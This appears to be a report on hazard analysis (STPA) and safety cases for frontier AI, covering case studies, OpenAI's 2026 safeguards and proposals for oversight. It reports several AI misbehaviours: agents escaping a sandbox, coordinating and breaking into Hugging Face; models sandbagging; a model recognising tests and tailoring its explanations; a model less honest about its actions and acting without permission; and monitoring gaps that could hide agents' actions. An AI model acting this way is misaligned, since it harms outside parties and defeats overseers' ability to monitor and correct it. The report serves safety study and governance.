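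The methods require different kinds of disclosure. A developer could close many of the STECA gaps by publishing who is responsible for what. To detect drift, an auditor would need figures tracked over time, such as the number and age of exceptions, the delay between alerts and interventions, and the amount of code per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing these in aggregate and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

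### Leaving society's losses at another level

Carlucci and colleagues recognise that defining losses from the developer's point of view appears to understate the stakes. They argue that society is a stakeholder at a higher level, affected by what the developer's system produces, and that mixing the levels would blur the system's boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to yield useful requirements. Barrett and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, make the opposite choice and include losses as large as economic collapse or human extinction.

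The argument about boundaries is good for hazards, which have to lie inside the system because the developer must be able to control them. It is much weaker for losses, because people outside the system can suffer them too. If a shop door crushes a toddler's hand, that injury belongs on the list of losses even though the toddler is not part of the door. Carlucci and colleagues could have kept the same boundary and the same eight hazards, and added deaths and injuries among outsiders to their losses.

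This addition might not reveal many new hazards, since severe harm to society from internal agents would usually begin with a loss of control inside the company. But it would change how the company ranks hazards. If an agent damages a hospital's computers, the developer loses money, reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, while patients may die. If the developer stops an agent needlessly, it loses some work and the public loses almost nothing. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore be too slow to stop an agent.

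The paper avoids this problem by leaving the ranking of hazards to people with operational data, but those people work for the developer. A regulator that required such an analysis should also require the list of losses to include losses to outsiders.

### STPA on three other AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three very different systems. The first uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to warn of sepsis in premature babies. The second uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third uses text-to-image models to generate pictures that artists use to plan videos.

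| System | Safety or performance losses | Social losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Death or injury of an infant, wasted time, a doctor's reputation | Privacy |
| Insulin dosing | Death or injury of the patient, efficiency, money | Comfort and autonomy |
| Image generation | Efficiency, quality, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

For each system, they drew three control structures that covered parts of its development and use. The unsafe control actions included malfunctions, poor design decisions, misuse, and communication failures between teams. In the sepsis system, for example, the data team could choose inputs that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Epic's first sepsis model had a closely related problem. With STPA, a team can identify that problem before anyone trains the model, although by 2024 researchers already knew to look for it.

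An AI system's position in the control structure can depend on a rule rather than on the software. If a hospital requires doctors to use the sepsis warning, the system constrains their decisions, whereas doctors keep that control if use is optional. Rismani and colleagues also found it hard to draw a boundary around a trained model, because developers choose its data and architecture but do not control what it learns. Analysts using STPA therefore have to place most of the controls around the model.

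Stakeholder input was uneven across the cases. For image generation, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, drawing on both model developers and artists. This is a good way to find losses an engineer might not think of, such as lost creativity. For the sepsis warning, where a mistake could kill a baby, the main sources were a preliminary meeting with the technical team and a published article. For insulin dosing, the lead author met regularly with two researchers. The paper describes no interviews with parents or people with diabetes, so the two cases with the most serious losses had the narrowest stakeholder input.

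Hong and colleagues cite two interview studies, one led by Rismani, in which practitioners hesitated to add hazard analysis to their fast, exploratory style of development. The practitioners said it would need time, incentives and support from managers.

### Language models as assistants

Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the work of STPA by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, assist with each step. Their example was a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged similar hazards until 50 were left. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

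The model was good at producing long lists, but someone still had to decide what mattered. One of the 50 merged hazards is that the system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. This entry combines damage to plants with the deaths of hikers, which need very different safeguards. Hong and colleagues then designed safeguards for three hazards as illustrations: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They did not include the hazard most likely to kill someone.

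They warn against relying on the model for the whole analysis, and note that developers without safety training may produce a superficial one. They support the approach with a single example, so the paper cannot show whether the model helps teams find more of the important hazards.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, and a separate instance of the model to group them into 35 types. They checked the scenarios and regard the types as candidates, not a complete list. A developer that used its own model to analyse its own agents would create hazard H-7, because the system under evaluation would influence the evaluation. A model from another company would be better, though it might miss some of the same hazards.

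### Does STPA find more hazards?

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. In the experiment, 21 students applied the methods to three systems, including a train door and anti-lock brakes. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement, but took beginners longer. The students rated the methods about equally easy to use.

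This evidence is useful, but it comes from a small group of students working on systems much simpler than an AI company. It also measures how many requirements the analysts wrote, and a longer list is better only if the extra requirements matter.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. They call this a standard property of qualitative methods rather than a flaw, because the analysts record their judgements and others can check them. But reviewers can check only the recorded judgements, which don't include hazards that nobody thought of.

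Having two teams work separately would help, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total. Together the teams found 23, so about two are still missing. Teams with similar training tend to miss the same hazards, so the number still missing is probably higher.

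Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, ran an exercise with a team of defenders and a team of attackers. The defenders used a security version of STPA to protect a group of surveillance drones that relied on AI, while the attackers used a modified version to plan attacks. Both teams named the same four losses, but the defenders listed death and injury first and the loss of sensitive information last, whereas the attackers listed the loss of information first. The teams also found most of the same hazards, but the defenders missed one, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

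The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which the defenders had anticipated 10. Ten of the 21 were judged at least partly successful. Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method enables defenders to anticipate attacks. It may, but the exercise had no third team using another method, or none, so it cannot show how much STPA contributed. The 11 attacks the defenders missed do count against the claim, in slides from a talk at SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, that STPA produces a "comprehensive list" of the ways a system can suffer a loss.

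### Finding hazards and preventing accidents

Google has the most experience with STPA on ordinary software. In 2021 it had a significant outage after a program cut the computing resources reserved for a critical service. The program makes such cuts when a service is not using what it has reserved, and it had received a usage figure that was far too low. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system did not notify anyone of the pending cut.

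Reducing a service's resources below its needs is an unsafe control action, and the false figure is a loss scenario in the feedback class. Google's engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated a cut, but less to the data it used. They report that analyses of other systems often show the same imbalance. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes how a diagram with only four boxes showed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

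Google says that each analysis takes engineer-weeks of work, and that its analyses have found hundreds of scenarios that engineers could deal with before they caused an outage. It does not compare outage rates before and after an analysis, or between systems with and without one. The number of scenarios found is a poor substitute for that comparison. If an analysis finds 200 scenarios, engineers fix 150, and 2% of those would otherwise have caused an outage, the analysis has prevented about three outages. If only 0.1% would have caused one, it has probably prevented none, and the engineers might have achieved more with other work.

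Google could measure the difference by choosing at random which of a large group of services to analyse first, giving the engineers of the other services the same amount of time for their usual reliability work, and counting the outages in both groups. Nobody could run the same experiment on catastrophic losses of control, so results from ordinary outages would be the closest available evidence, although software outages differ from a model that works against its controls.

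A hazard analysis also helps only if someone carries it out. Holthaus reports that about half the registrants for Google's first three-day STPA workshop did not attend, and that most attendees did not then try the method on their own systems. In an earlier two-day course, it was hard to teach people to choose the right level of detail for a control structure. Google is now developing recorded lessons with templates. Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes efforts to make the method more practical for commercial software.

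AI developers can act on H-4 before there is better evidence about STPA. It takes little effort to name a person who can restrict a model already in use, or to require staff to retest the monitoring before each new model gets access to the codebase. The tests will take time and may delay the use of a new model, but without them the developer would be relying on safeguards it had tested only on a different model.

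## Safety cases for frontier AI models

In Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, a generic developer must keep its safeguards at least as strong as its models. A safety case would have to convince someone outside the developer's team that it does. Researchers began drafting safety cases for frontier models in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally full safety cases, before certain training runs continue. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, which made safety cases more necessary but also harder to write.

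### No single use and no fixed domain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, defines a safety case much as other industries do. The wording that Anthropic adopted for some early safety case sketches requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". SMIRK had one application, braking for pedestrians, and one environment, a simulated country road in daylight. A frontier model has no single application or environment, since the same model can write a poem, repair a hospital's database and look for weaknesses in a power company's network.

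The usual order of work also changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that aircraft engineers write a specification and then show that the system meets it. Developers of a frontier model train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Their findings go out of date when users discover new prompts, or when somebody gives the model new tools or *fine-tunes* it (trains it further on selected examples). A company that builds a product on another company's model may not know that the model has changed.

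A frontier model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so testing can itself cause a distribution shift. The shop door's camera can encounter mittens that its tests didn't cover, but it behaves the same whether or not a tester is present.

### The cyber inability argument

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out this *inability argument* for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They were from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They offered the template as a proof of concept and used a simpler notation than SMIRK's.

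The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide all attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the case if one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This part of the argument depends on the developer's conduct rather than on limits on the model's capabilities, and its weakest inference is that the developer will react in time. Harm could spread faster than the response, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If it has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model at all.

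For conventional attacks, the developer writes *risk models*, each of which combines an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In the worked example, the AI model helps a technical person with no security training match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that an AI model unable to enable these is unlikely to be dangerous in others. This assumes that tasks that are easier for people are also easier for AI models. An AI model might also be useless to a beginner, who cannot tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, but still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template should also cover attackers who become more productive without becoming more skilled.

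The next step replaces the real attack with proxy tasks called *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the participant must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the model can discover weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The claim holds if the model's help does not raise the beginner to an apprentice's score. The weakest inference is that exercise scores predict real attacks. The people who supply the human baseline lack a real attacker's motives, and evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on.

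Even a score of zero proves less than it seems to. If a model fails 40 independent tasks of similar difficulty, the 3/*p* rule shows only that its success rate is below 7.5%. At a rate of 7.5%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. (Real attempts on one target are not independent, but software can make them very cheaply.)

Finally, the developer has to infer the model's true ability from its score. This requires *elicitation*, a serious effort to get the best performance out of the model by giving it tools, trying many prompts and fine-tuning it on successful examples. The developer may still underestimate the model if somebody else can do this better, such as a government with a secret collection of software weaknesses to train it on. The model could also deliberately underperform (*sandbagging*). In 2024, Goemans and colleagues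 thought this very unlikely with the models of the time. They proposed fine-tuning as a check, but noted that it can fail to bring out an ability if the training examples are poorly suited to the model.

These doubts accumulate across the sub-claims of a safety case. If the conclusion needs eight independent sub-claims and the developer is 95% confident of each, the probability that all eight are true is only 66%. If one is false, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show it. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities in later work. They also assume some claims of completeness without evidence, including the claim that they have identified all the main reasons a test might understate a model's ability. They say this kind of uncertainty may be the core challenge for frontier safety cases.

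### When the model is capable

In 2024, developers relied largely on inability arguments. By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer make one about cyberattacks for its newest model. The company determined on 7 August that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. The level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which addresses severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

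The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences, and that they found previously unknown flaws. One flaw, in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Discovering such flaws is one of the two abilities in the template's worked example. The exercise does not show what a beginner could do with the model, since OpenAI's staff organised it. But once a developer's agents have found a serious flaw in widely used software, the developer cannot base a safety case on the agents being unable to find such flaws.

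An inability argument may still work for weaker models. For the strongest ones, Goemans and colleagues describe two alternatives. A *control* argument is that the safeguards prevent harm even if the model is capable of it. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model will consistently behave well even though it could do harm. They also cite Clymer and colleagues (2024), who add a fourth type, *deference*, in which people rely on the judgement of AI systems they have reason to trust. Those systems would then need a safety argument of their own, so for now the case has to depend on control and trustworthiness.

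### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

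Before the attack, a developer could have argued that it was safe to test dangerous capabilities because the models ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. This argument would have assumed that agents could not escape, that they could not cooperate, and that staff would notice an escape in time to stop it. All three assumptions proved false in a single incident. The test was itself meant to produce evidence about safety, so a safety case must also treat evaluations as hazards. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test.

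OpenAI concludes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes.

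Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, this tested the system on an accident the developers already knew about. An incident in September is better evidence. Containment failed again when a model got through a gap in the internet restrictions during training, but the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

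OpenAI calls its combination of safeguards "defense in depth". Like the beam and limiter on the shop door, the layers multiply each other's effect only if they fail independently, and an agent that escapes might also disable the monitoring. This is a realistic possibility, because a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings in October. A control argument should therefore include tests in which the attacker tries to defeat several layers at once.

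### Tests that a model may recognise

A trustworthiness argument needs evidence of how a model behaves when nothing stops it from doing harm, and the obvious source is its behaviour in tests. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes on one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks fell from 18.8% with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 3.4% with Astra. However, when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, the model began to detect when it was being watched and altered its explanations to suit the study.

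Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. As an invented example, suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and always behaves well in those. In the other 20% it behaves as it would in normal use, and breaks the rules 17% of the time. The measured rate is then 0.2 × 17% = 3.4%, a fifth of the rate in normal use. There is no evidence that this explains Astra's result, but an evaluator could not tell such a model from one that breaks the rules 3.4% of the time in normal use by looking at the benchmark figure alone. A larger benchmark would make the measured rate more precise, but no closer to the rate in normal use.

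Developers can partly check for this by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in those tests of evading oversight, though Astra still had difficulty hiding its reasoning during complex tasks. Monitoring becomes less useful if training rewards reasoning that merely looks good. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders used in training. OpenAI also recommends measuring how often models recognise tests and setting limits beyond which work must stop.

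Unfavourable test results are easier to interpret than favourable ones. OpenAI withheld the next version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. A model that misbehaves in a test gives its developer a good reason to stop, whether or not it recognised the test. Good behaviour is weaker evidence because the model may have recognised the test, but a safety case for release needs evidence of good behaviour.

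### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that such cases can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

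The documents would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitoring detects problems. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report on the proposal, describes the review process:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
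3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case.

Internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

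The dissent report is the best part of the proposal because it gives one person the job of finding what the authors overlooked. This addresses the confirmation bias that critics saw in the Nimrod case, and in the SMIRK project it might have led somebody to ask about the road worker. The individual veto is also stronger than Waymo's process, in which a board weighs all the results together. But everyone with a veto works for a company that loses money and time when a run stops. The published guidelines also do not state how much risk is too much, so a leader could approve a weak case without breaking any rule.

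The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, covers released models and some risks from internal use. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These measures cover some of what the guidelines omit, but OpenAI still decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

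### Can the evidence support the argument?

Supporters of frontier safety cases make a fairly modest claim. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched an inability argument but stated that they did not claim it would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. Goemans and colleagues argue that even an imperfect case makes developers reason more carefully and shows where people disagree. The July incident supports this argument to some extent. A written case for the sandbox would have had to state that the agents could not communicate with each other, and a reviewer could have asked for a test of that claim.

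The opposing view is that a safety case's structure makes the evidence look better than it is. Goemans and colleagues share some of this concern, and chose a qualitative risk threshold because a numerical one would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on established safety assurance from older industries to argue for rethinking the foundations of frontier safety cases.

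Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, try to adapt the method itself. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in AI safety cases and offer reusable templates for combining them. They add four patterns for problems that older safety cases rarely had to solve:

- developers discover capabilities through testing instead of specifying them
- there is no correct answer to compare the system with
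- the model keeps changing after approval
- a decision depends on whether a risk crosses a threshold

To address the second problem, the developer argues that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This is practical, but often nobody has shown that the old system was safe. Risk can also build up if developers compare each model only with the previous one. If each release is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, the risk can double after about 15 releases, even though every comparison looked acceptable. Developers should therefore compare each release with a fixed baseline.

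For models that change over time, Lee and colleagues link the safety case's claims to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system. For example, a developer could link the claim "staff will notice an escape in time" to the actual delay between escapes and alerts. This would address one of the main weaknesses of a case that is written once and filed away, provided that somebody has the authority to act when the measurement gets worse.

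The worked example is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where mistakes can be unfair and expensive but would not kill thousands of people. Better templates also do not produce the missing evidence about how a model behaves when it does not recognise a test.

At present, a safety case for a model at the Critical level is more useful for finding reasons to stop than for justifying a decision to proceed. It is still worth having if the developer stops when an essential claim lacks support. OpenAI has sometimes stopped, by withholding a model and by pausing training. But it treats a full safety case as an aspiration, which leaves it room to continue with a weaker one.

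### Who would judge the case

A nuclear operator or aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission, but those available to assess frontier models have much less power.

| Possible judge | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's senior leaders | Veto a training run | They work for the company that wants the run |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversee decisions about safeguards | It belongs to the same organisation |
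| METR and Redwood Research | Review safeguards and publish findings | They had not verified OpenAI's repairs |
| AISI | Test models before release | It sees only models that companies choose to submit |

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that the institute does not certify models and cannot block the release of one it considers dangerous. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules at the same hearing, while Google DeepMind and Meta declined to endorse them. OpenAI had already called for mandatory national requirements in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules.

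In October, Anthropic and OpenAI sent detailed proposals to California, whose governor had ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the proposals. Anthropic wants independent assessors to examine developers' safety claims and publish the results. If the assessors confirm a risk of catastrophic harm, the state's attorney general could ask a court to suspend the model's release, internal use or further development. OpenAI also supports independent technical assessments, along with a separate annual audit of whether companies follow their own rules and the law. Its proposal would also require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises.

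Anthropic's version gives the assessors' judgement more force, because a court could act on it against the developer's wishes. It would also pay the assessors from a state-managed fund, so they would not depend on the companies they assess. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that both this kind of independence and having enough qualified people matter. However, these proposals come from the companies that the rules would bind. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are sincere, but that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared the positions of five large developers and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

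An assessor would also need to know how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave that decision to someone outside the developer's safety team, because it involves weighing the model's benefits against harm to people who may never use it. Aviation has a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but no public authority has set a comparable figure for frontier models. Two assessors could therefore accept all the evidence in a safety case and still disagree about its conclusion.

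InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They do not say who would enforce this. The thresholds would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so an outside assessor could not verify whether a model had reached the threshold that requires the company to demonstrate its safeguards.
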